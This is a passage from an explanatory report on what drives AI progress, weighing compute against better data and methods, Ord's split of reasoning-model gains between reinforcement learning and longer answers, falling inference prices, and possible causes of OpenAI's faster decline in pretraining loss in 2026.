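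Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from data at no more than about threefold, partly because most older web collections in a large comparison were within a factor of three of each other. That comparison used 10 to 1,000 times as much compute as the largest runs by Patel and Han, who suspect that careful selection matters less for large models. A small model can absorb only a limited amount of text, so it benefits from the best, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. If the developer of a large model discards too much text, the model has to train on the same pages many times, which works less well.

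The 3.7-fold figure has the opposite problem, because it leaves out some of the gains from better methods. Patel and Han argue that better model designs mattered mainly because they made larger training runs possible. Very large models can become unstable during training or run out of memory, and many inventions solved those problems. An experiment with small models doesn't measure this benefit. The experiment also starts in 2019, after the Transformer had replaced the LSTM, so it omits the largest gain in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. In their ablations, Gundlach and colleagues also found only modest gains from later design changes, so the two studies are more consistent than their headline figures suggest.

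Progress from better data may also be harder to sustain. The web doesn't grow fast enough to supply ever larger models, and developers can gain only so much by selecting from the same pages. Companies now train on large amounts of AI-written text, but Patel and Han did not test how well this works.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most leading companies keep their training methods secret, but a public competition provides a detailed record of improvement at small scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. They all use the same hardware, eight Nvidia H100 chips, and each model must reach a loss of 3.28 on the same collection of web text.

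The starting program took 45 minutes. By January 2025, after about twenty records, the time was under three minutes, a 15-fold improvement in less than eight months. The average record cut the time by about 13%, and none cut it by more than about a third. One of the larger early gains came from a new optimiser called Muon.

Progress was therefore fast and came in many small steps, unlike the pattern in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. Part of the reason is that contestants measured time rather than FLOP. One record came from a newer version of the software that runs on the chips, which did not reduce the FLOP, and storing numbers in fewer bits helped with others. Contestants also tuned everything for one small model and one target, and some of the early records came from adopting techniques that others had already published.

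The 15-fold gain can't be converted into a yearly rate for leading models, but the contest shows that many small improvements can add up to a large one on the same data and hardware. Patel and Han's 3.7-fold gain may therefore understate what a determined team can achieve, since they used general-purpose recipes that nobody had tuned for their test.

### Has algorithmic progress dominated?

Kaplan, whose 2020 rule the Chinchilla researchers corrected, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In December 2026, he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). He said that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute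 had typically been too high.

Methods account for more than half of the logarithmic growth only if efficiency improves faster than compute grows. The table shows whether it does under each estimate, assuming that compute grows 4.1-fold a year.

| Estimate | Period | Efficiency gain per year | Share due to methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 31% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 34% |
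| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 42% |
| Ho and colleagues | Models up to 2025 | 6 | 56% |

Only the newest estimate supports Kaplan, and by a small margin, but the others are narrower. They cover pretraining, or small models after pretraining, and two end in 2023. None covers 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

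A pretraining study can miss much of the improvement between models, as Kaplan's own data show. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Almost all of that improvement must have come from changes after pretraining, which could include more compute for reinforcement learning or for each answer as well as better methods.

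The limit of 10^26 FLOP is more direct evidence. The largest training runs probably passed that level in 2025, so a leading model that used less compute a year later must owe its advantage to something other than a larger training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which rules out a large hidden amount of compute after pretraining.

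But Kaplan said only "most" models, and a commenter on that post points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. The high price of Mythos also suggests this. If the strongest models were the exceptions, compute could still have been important for them.

The high public estimates also don't show that compute grew more slowly than people thought. If outsiders had overestimated the compute of every Claude model by a factor of three, their growth rate would still be right. It would be too high only if the overestimate increased over time. For example, if effective compute grew 24.6-fold a year but actual compute grew only threefold, methods must have improved 8.2-fold a year, and their share of progress would rise from 56% to 66%.

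*My picture of the present in AI* puts the share of overall progress due to algorithms even higher, at perhaps 60% or 80%. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a 60% share requires efficiency to improve 8.3-fold a year, which is within the uncertainty of the newest estimate. An 80% share would require about a 280-fold improvement, far beyond any estimate here. That share is plausible only if compute grows much more slowly; if compute doubled each year, for example, efficiency would need to improve 16-fold.

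Kaplan's claim is therefore credible for recent Claude models, while evidence for the industry as a whole points to something closer to an even split. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better methods. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for answering customers' questions, but experiments also use a great deal of compute.

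Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. In this model, a company that quadruples its research compute with the same labour finds better methods about 1.9 times as fast. The company can then spend far more on hardware to find ways to make its final training run efficient, while the run itself stays the same size.

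## Are reasoning models a new method or more computing per answer?

Reasoning models are both a new method and more computing per answer. Reinforcement learning (RL) was a new way to train language models to reason, but its main effect in the first reasoning models was to make long answers worth the extra computing. Those models were only slightly better than their predecessors at the same answer length. Later models have also improved at a fixed answer length and at a fixed price, so longer answers can't account for all the progress since.

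### How a model learns to reason at length

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a numerical solution. The program checks only the final answer, but training makes all the steps in a successful attempt more likely and those in a failed attempt less likely.

If attempts that check the arithmetic succeed more often, the model will learn to check its arithmetic more often, without anyone having to write out the reasoning for it to copy. Attempts also tend to get longer. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, they grew from about 500 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) to about 9,000, although DeepSeek had set no target for length. According to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, OpenAI combines this kind of RL with further training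 on high-quality data. OpenAI's o3 can also search the web or run code partway through its reasoning.

A simple calculation shows why RL affects both the quality of short answers and the useful length of long ones. Suppose a model makes an error in 2% of its steps, and any unrepaired error ruins the answer. Suppose RL then teaches the model to notice and repair nine out of ten errors.

| | Errors left per step | Chance that 10 steps are all right | Chance that 100 steps are all right |
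|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2% | 82% | 13% |
| After RL | 0.2% | 98% | 82% |

Reinforcement learning improves the model's ten-step answers, but its larger effect is to make hundred-step answers worth attempting. The developer pays for the training once, while the extra 90 steps cost money every time the model gives a hundred-step answer.

### Splitting the gain in two

In October 2025 Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, estimated how much of the improvement came from each. Ord, who works at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, needed a reasoning model and the model its developer had built it from. He used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed that its starting point was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users call 3.6. His method has four steps:

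1. Plot the reasoning model's score at several reasoning lengths against the logarithm of the number of tokens. The points fall close to a straight line.
2. Read off the line's height at the number of tokens the older model used.
3. Subtract the older model's score. The difference is the gain from RL at a fixed length.
4. Count the rest of the climb, up to the reasoning model's best score, as the gain from longer reasoning.

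| Benchmark | Gain from RL at a fixed length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice mathematics exams) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH benchmark, the last 28 points required up to 30 times as many tokens, or about 5.7 points per doubling. The gain from RL alone was therefore roughly equal to the gain from doubling the answer's length.

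Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier used the same data to credit about half the gain to RL. They compared the older model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode off. But even in that mode, the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so some of the gain they credited to RL came from length, an error that Ord's method removes.

Ord's percentages are still rough, because they come from one pair of models and assume a straight line, which can't be right near 0% or 100%. That error matters most for the AIME result, where he found that S-shaped curves made the gain from RL look somewhat larger, but still much smaller than the gain from length. The choice of models now looks sound, because 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical pretraining losses in Anthropic's data. If 3.7 did have a better starting point, the true gain from RL was even smaller than he estimated.

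More importantly, the split depends on which change we count first, as it did for sorting methods and the Transformer. Ord counts RL first and then the longer answer. To reverse the order, we would need to know how much the older model would have gained from 30 times as many tokens. Nobody measured this, so the last two rows of the table use invented values.

| Order of changes | Credit to RL | Credit to longer reasoning |
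|---|---|---|
| RL first, then longer reasoning | 6 points (18%) | 28 points (82%) |
| Longer reasoning first, if it adds 10 points without RL | 24 points (71%) | 10 points (29%) |
| Longer reasoning first, if it adds nothing without RL | 34 points (100%) | 0 points |

Ord's order suits his question, which is how much of the improvement customers lose if they won't pay for long answers. On MATH, they lose 28 of the 34 points. RL made the extra computing useful, so most of the gain required both the method and the computing. The result doesn't show that the older model could have gained those 28 points just by running for longer.

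### What GPT-4o and o3 have in common

OpenAI's models went through the same change, and Kaplan's essay on pretraining loss compares several of them. Faisal (2026) gives the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
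| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, so o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o must have come almost entirely from later stages. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, was better at predicting text and scored ten points above GPT-4o. Better pretraining still helped, but the later stages added about twice as much.

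*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the 22-point gain to RL. The comparison can't establish how much, because the scores don't separate the effect of RL from those of longer reasoning, tools and better training data. OpenAI says that in developing o3 it increased both RL training compute and reasoning at inference a further tenfold. The losses also don't prove that the three models had identical starting points, since OpenAI measured loss only on its own code. To isolate the effect of RL, OpenAI would have to test o3 with no more tokens than GPT-4o used.

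In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes the methods developers add to a model as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. He may be right that GPT-4o already had the ability that o3 displayed, but even then, developers could not have told from the loss how much remained to be harnessed, since two models with the same loss can score 22 points apart.

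### Why more RL gets expensive

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) next asks whether developers can keep improving models by giving them more RL. He starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, which plot the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam, against the logarithm of compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

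RL therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases as the number of tokens the model writes for the same improvement, so ten times as much RL helps about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. Going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. A later graph for o3 fits this, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Part of the reason is that RL provides little feedback. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token, while in the kind of RL described above, it may get only a single mark, right or wrong, for an attempt of 10,000 tokens. Ord estimates that RL supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

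At first, RL still improved models for little extra compute, because developers started with so little of it. The next table shows total training compute after each tenfold increase in RL compute, with pretraining set to 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

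Each row adds roughly the same improvement, but the early rows add almost nothing to the cost of the whole training run, while the later ones multiply it. A chart from xAI in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached the third row. The chart had no numbers, so it is weak evidence about xAI and no evidence about other companies.

Ord also estimated how much more RL compute it would take to deliver an improvement like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, RL compute would have to grow a million-fold. For a model like Grok 4, which used 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing each chip with five data centres of that size and using five years of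 the world's electricity.

Ord thought developers might manage one more cheap tenfold increase in RL. Since he also believed that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile, he concluded that longer reasoning was the only way left to turn more compute into better performance. One commenter on his post replied that companies had enormous incentives to invent more efficient forms of RL. Another answered that we can't tell from an incentive whether a discovery will take two years or two hundred.

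The estimate assumes that training methods stay the same, but they changed. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so recent progress required far less than a million-fold increase. Pretraining is also producing gains again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5. But he finds steady pretraining gains from GPT-5.3 onwards, and Cotra and Denain date the faster decline in loss to early 2026. Ord's argument about RL may hold for a fixed method, but it predicted poorly how much models would improve.

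### Charts that make steep costs look gentle

Companies usually present the benefits of longer reasoning on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal increase in the score requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) points out that Moore's law also appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but with the benefit on the logarithmic axis instead of the compute.

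Simple repetition can produce a similar line, so such a line doesn't prove that a model reasons well. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it needs about 22 attempts for a 20% chance of at least one success and about 160 for an 80% chance. On a benchmark with easy and hard problems, the score rises over a wider range of attempts. The study *Large Language Monkeys* ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best result. Scores rose in nearly straight lines between 20% and 80%, much like o1's. Ord guesses that o1 does better than repetition, but he couldn't confirm it from OpenAI's graphs because their compute axes had no numbers.

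The first results for o3 show how misleading these charts can be. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, o1 had scored 32%, and o3 scored 88% a few months later. But the most expensive version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would charge $3. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on puzzles of the same kind. Since OpenAI hadn't tested o1 and o3 at the same cost, nobody could tell how much better o3 was.

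Ord expected the cost of a given result to fall about fourfold a year, with better methods contributing a factor of 3 and cheaper computing a factor of 1.4. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction would take five years, and he estimated that AI could match o3's score at human cost around 2030.

### The falling price of the same ability

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than fourfold a year. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that it falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold.

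Those figures are prices per token, which can mislead if a cheap model needs more tokens to reach the same answer. Ruiloba Portilla multiplied price by the number of tokens each model used on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, he tracked the cheapest model that reached it. The median cost fell 73-fold a year.

This estimate depends heavily on which trends are included and how they are weighted. An average that gives more weight to the better-fitting trends is 32,000-fold a year, because the trend for one low score begins with o1, which was exceptionally expensive. Without that trend, the average is 27-fold a year. The table shows how long it would take, at various rates, to cancel the 30-fold increase in tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 1,000-fold gap for o3.

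| Yearly fall in price | Time to cancel a 30-fold increase | Time to cancel a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Ord's assumption) | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 9-fold | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 27-fold | 1.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 50-fold | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 73-fold | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |

At any of the three faster rates, most of the extra cost of the first reasoning models would have disappeared within about a year. Ord was right that customers pay for long reasoning with every answer, but the price of a given level of ability falls quickly.

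Cheaper hardware explains little of this fall in price. If computation per dollar grows by 49% a year, it accounts for only about a tenth of a 50-fold fall on a logarithmic scale. Better training and smaller models matter more. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model size relative to the Chinchilla recommendation has been shrinking by about 42% a year. Training a small model on more text than recommended wastes some training compute, but it makes every later answer cheaper.

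Part of the fall in prices could come from companies accepting lower profits rather than from lower costs. Developers may also have tuned cheap models to do well on popular benchmarks, in which case the price of the underlying ability has fallen by less than these figures. Neither seems likely to account for most of a fall this large.

### Larger tasks also need more compute

The price of a fixed ability can fall while the most advanced models use more and more compute. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the bill can rise either because a model uses more compute on the same work or because it does more work, just as a person charges more for a week-long job than for an hour-long one.

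He suggests measuring a model's cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same task. In the following example, a person charges $100 an hour.

| Model | Task length | Human cost | AI cost | AI cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 hour | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| Newer model, same efficiency | 10 hours | $1,000 | $50 | 5% |
| Newer model, heavier reasoning | 10 hours | $1,000 | $500 | 50% |

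Both newer models can do longer tasks than the older one, but they cost far more per task. The first would still be worth using after many more such improvements, each with the same increase in relative cost. The second already costs half as much as a person, so one more doubling of its relative cost would eliminate its cost advantage.

Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, although he thinks some results, such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, depended on much more reasoning. He offers no measurements, and the data in his charts are invented to illustrate the idea. A reader of his essay proposed testing it by checking whether the cost of AI runs doubles faster than the time horizon. If it does, the cost of using AI to replace an hour of human work is rising.

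Ord has argued elsewhere that the hourly costs of some models are already close to human costs. This could be true even if Greenblatt is right about the general trend. Greenblatt thinks a model's cost rises in proportion to task length up to a point, after which further gains become much more expensive. On work that is easy to check, he thinks a model might need eight times as much compute for a task twice as long, which would quadruple its cost relative to a person's. The same model could then be very cheap on an hour-long task but cost nearly as much as a person on the longest tasks it can complete.

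This matters for METR's time horizon because METR doesn't hold the cost of an attempt constant. A longer horizon means models can do more, but not necessarily at the same cost per hour of work.

### Do newer models do more with the same number of tokens?

Ruiloba Portilla also compared models at fixed token budgets. He grouped benchmark results by the number of tokens used and the half-year in which each model came out, then averaged the scores of the ten best models in each group. Later models scored higher with the same number of tokens. On most of the benchmarks, they could also use more tokens before their scores levelled off.

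In every period, the benefit of additional tokens shrank and eventually ran out. Newer models start from a higher score and can keep improving over more tokens, but the gain from each additional token showed no consistent trend over time.

Ord had been unimpressed by improvements that only reduce the computing needed for a given score by a constant factor. Suppose a model gains 20 points each time it uses ten times as many tokens, and its successor scores 20 points higher with any given number of tokens. The successor needs a tenth as many tokens for the same score. One such improvement can't offset exponential growth in the computing needed for higher scores, but a similar improvement every year can, because the computing needed for a given score then falls exponentially.

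These averages probably overstate the progress. Companies released more models in later periods, and the ten best of a large group usually outscore the ten best of a small one. A token from a large model also takes more computing than one from a small model, so a fixed number of tokens isn't a fixed amount of computing. The price data don't have this second problem, and they also show large improvements.

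More reasoning is only a partial substitute for more training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. The less trained models used about 14 times as many tokens. (Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold, but his own token counts give 14-fold.)

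A cleaner comparison uses two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one, and it scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

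### Turning long reasoning into training

A developer can also use long reasoning to make later answers shorter. The developer has a model reason at great length about many problems, keeps the solutions that pass a check, and trains another model on them. One reader of *How Well Does RL Scale?* objected that Ord treats the inference compute as something every answer will always need, when this process can replace some of it with compute used once, in training.

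Suppose a model uses 30,000 tokens to solve a certain kind of problem. Its developer generates a million solutions, using 30 billion tokens, and trains a new model on them that uses only 3,000 tokens per problem. Each later answer saves 27,000 tokens, so the developer recovers the 30 billion after about 1.1 million answers, not counting the computing used for the extra training. A popular model could give that many answers quickly.

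How much companies gain from this isn't public. Ruiloba Portilla notes that falling prices and smaller models make such training data cheaper to produce, but his data can't show whether companies are using the process to build ever better models. The process also works best where a program can check the answers, which is where RL already works well.

### Is the 2025 result still true?

Ord's 82% is still a reasonable estimate for Anthropic's step from an ordinary model to its first reasoning model, if we count the effect of RL before the effect of longer reasoning. His more general finding, that each gain from longer reasoning takes more computing than the last, also holds for models released in 2026.

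However, the only direct estimate compares a reasoning model with an ordinary one, so it doesn't describe how one generation of reasoning models improves on the last. Ord himself said that comparing successive reasoning models was the more important test. Outsiders can't make that comparison properly, because each new model may also have better pretraining, different training data and new tools. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about the speed-up of 2024, when heavier use of RL, longer reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months.

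Progress since then suggests that longer answers are not the whole explanation. Epoch AI found that reasoning models' scores kept rising at a steeper rate, whereas a one-time 30-fold increase in answer length should have raised scores once and then left them rising at the old rate. A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The commenter suspects that each change came when the company began using RL for reasoning on a large scale. Steadily lengthening answers could also produce a steeper trend, but they would not make the same ability cheaper or raise scores at a fixed number of tokens.

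The evidence from 2026 suggests that longer reasoning still raises the best score a current model can reach, at a steep cost, while better training lets each new generation match the previous generation's scores for much less. Nobody has published the figures needed to work out what share of the latest gains comes from each.

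## Why has pretraining improved faster since early 2026?

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI fell behind on pretraining, then caught up by training larger models again and applying about two years of accumulated research. Its pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as in the years before. Help from AI may also have contributed, and OpenAI's way of measuring loss may exaggerate the change. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor matters, because OpenAI published the losses without saying how much compute it used for training.

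### What OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki released the losses of 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, as a measure that developers could use to agree on safety limits. OpenAI tested all of them on the same held-out part of its own code. The table combines approximate values from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) with the losses of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 given earlier. The last column converts each loss, L, into e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token.

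| Model | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 42% |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% |

Pachocki says solutions to long-open mathematics problems began to appear one after another once OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects further major abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know which abilities.

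Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the result doesn't depend on it. The exact ratio is uncertain because the second line covers only about nine months. Techkoll reports that METR gets ratios from four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend.

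The first line also averages over very uneven progress. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz sees little difference even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The sevenfold figure therefore understates how much the fall in 2026 differs from that plateau, though the fall is much less unusual when compared with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

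Part of the plateau may come from counting the same pretraining run more than once. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses. If OpenAI built all three on one pretrained model, o1 and o3 add flat points to the graph that don't reflect failed attempts to improve pretraining.

### How much effective compute the fall requires

We can estimate how much effective compute OpenAI would have needed from the earlier scaling law, loss = E + A·C^(−α), if C includes the gain from better methods as well as training compute. To lower the loss from L₁ to L₂, a developer has to multiply effective compute by:

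((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor, E, or the exponent, α, for this test, so the table uses several values. Each row starts from a loss of 0.90 and gives the growth in effective compute needed over one year. The last column compares the logarithms of the two growth factors.

| E | α | For a fall of 0.022 | For a fall of 0.156 | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
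| 0 | 0.05 | 1.6-fold | 45-fold | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.1-fold | 20,000-fold | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.8-fold | 140-fold | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.5-fold | 27-fold | 8.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 2.1-fold | 1,500-fold | 9.6 |

If one scaling law applies throughout, effective compute must have started growing about eight to ten times as fast on a logarithmic scale. This ratio hardly depends on the assumptions, though the amount of compute depends on them greatly. The exponent cancels out of the ratio, and a higher floor only makes it larger.

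With ordinary scaling, the loss should fall by less each year, because constant growth in effective compute shrinks the gap between the loss and its floor by a constant percentage. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and better pretraining methods add a factor of 2.8, as in two of the earlier estimates, effective compute grows 11.5-fold a year. With the floor E at 0.5 and the exponent α at 0.10, the loss would then fall by 0.087 in the first year, 0.068 in the second and 0.053 in the third. For the loss to fall steadily, effective compute would have to grow faster each year. Under the same assumptions, a second year at the 2026 pace would take another 27,000-fold increase in effective compute.

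By this standard, the plateau is as odd as the fall that followed it. A yearly drop of 0.022 is a quarter of what ordinary growth would have produced, and a yearly drop of 0.156 is nearly twice what it would have produced. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-4, progress looks normal. Going from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in November 2026 would have required effective compute to grow between 2-fold and 12-fold a year, for α from 0.15 to 0.05 and a floor of 0.5. The industry's usual growth could have supplied that, but it doesn't explain why so much of the progress came in the last nine months.

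The weakest assumption in this calculation is that better methods act only like extra compute. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, improve the exponent itself. If OpenAI found such a method in 2026, it needed less additional compute than the table suggests.

### Two years of progress arriving at once

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that public information already explains most of the break. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Before that, gw says, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. The company would meanwhile have gained far more computing power than its training runs used. Once it had solved its technical problems, it could increase the size of its runs several times in quick succession.

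The timing is plausible. Spud appeared close to METR's February break, and gw estimates that five to six months separated it from GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for at least one more run.

A two-year backlog could also be large enough. Two years of ordinary growth would multiply effective compute by 11.5², or about 130, which is a factor of 17 from training compute times a factor of 8 from better methods. With a floor of 0.5, nine months of progress at the 2026 pace requires a factor of only 32 if α is 0.10, but about 1,000 if α is 0.05, which is far more than the backlog would provide.

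Larger runs would also make some of the stored research more valuable because, as Davidson notes, some methods help more at larger scale. These methods would have had little visible effect while OpenAI's runs stayed small, then lowered the loss sharply when the company made its runs larger.

GPT-4.5 also fits this account. It was an unusually large model, and Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out much later. OpenAI had therefore already reached that level by using more compute, before it went back to models with higher losses. Part of the fall in loss in 2026 was a return to the level of GPT-4.5.

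The main weakness of this evidence is that none of it includes the size of a training run. Brockman had an obvious interest in presenting a new model as a breakthrough, and gw doesn't claim the account is definitely true, only that other explanations need to beat it. The account also does little to explain progress at Anthropic, where Kaplan reports frontier progress without especially large training runs.

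### Better data and help from AI

Better training data probably contributed to the speedup, but past progress in data was too slow to explain it alone. Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from data, which is only about 1.5-fold a year. In most rows of the table, that rate would have had to rise to between 27-fold and thousands-fold a year to explain the whole change. OpenAI may have released two years of data improvements together, in which case better data is part of the backlog.

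The case for AI help comes mostly from another company. Davidson (2026) reports in *Updates from METR report* that METR concluded progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI was the main reason. This is evidence that better methods alone can speed up progress. But a doubling is much less than sevenfold, and METR measured capability scores, not loss. METR also thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, and large-scale RL may have been one of them, as nostalgebraist suspects.

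Pachocki seems to expect the largest effect of AI on pretraining to come later. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that he acknowledges a steep acceleration in 2026 but says an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably happen from 2027. That would be an odd way to put it if AI had already caused most of the 2026 acceleration, but he doesn't rule out that AI made a smaller contribution.

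The sharpness of the break doesn't show whether AI agents or a backlog caused it. AI agents improved gradually, so their contribution should bend the curve gradually, while a backlog might produce a corner. But Cotra and Denain fitted straight lines, which always meet at a corner, and there are too few models on either side of the break to tell a corner from a smooth bend.

### Could the measurement be wrong?

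Toby Ord raised the possibility that the graph's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. One of his concerns is that the test consists of code. Recent models train more on code, so their loss on it could fall faster than their loss on other text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) mentions choosing how much code to include as one of the unglamorous ways developers may still improve pretraining.

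The best reply comes from Ivanov's experiment in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used three collections of text (code, web pages and miscellaneous material), all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three collections were strongly correlated, and the choice between them made little difference to his main result.

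This makes it less likely that code alone created the break, but it doesn't rule that out for OpenAI. Ivanov tested none of its closed models, and correlations between individual datasets within his collections were sometimes weaker. Even with a strong correlation, one company's models could improve more on code than on other data. Testing on OpenAI's own code adds another risk, because newer models may have trained on similar company code even if they never saw the test files. If AI models wrote some of the test code, its style may be easier for their successors to predict.

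Another possible problem is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, equally good predictions would give a 5% higher loss, and GPT-4o's 0.90 would equal about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale.

Correcting for this would remove part of the plateau. The earlier decline would be roughly 0.01 to 0.02 a year steeper, and the ratio would fall from seven to about four or five. The correction wouldn't explain why loss fell so quickly in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again that year.

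OpenAI also admits that it had only a small amount of held-out text. This makes each loss less precise, but every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually difficult file would raise all the losses together. Random error is therefore less worrying than text that happens to favour newer models. Mowshowitz thinks the graph's shape could be an artefact but doubts it. That seems fair, since the known flaws could plausibly shrink the break but none obviously creates it.

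### What Anthropic's curve adds

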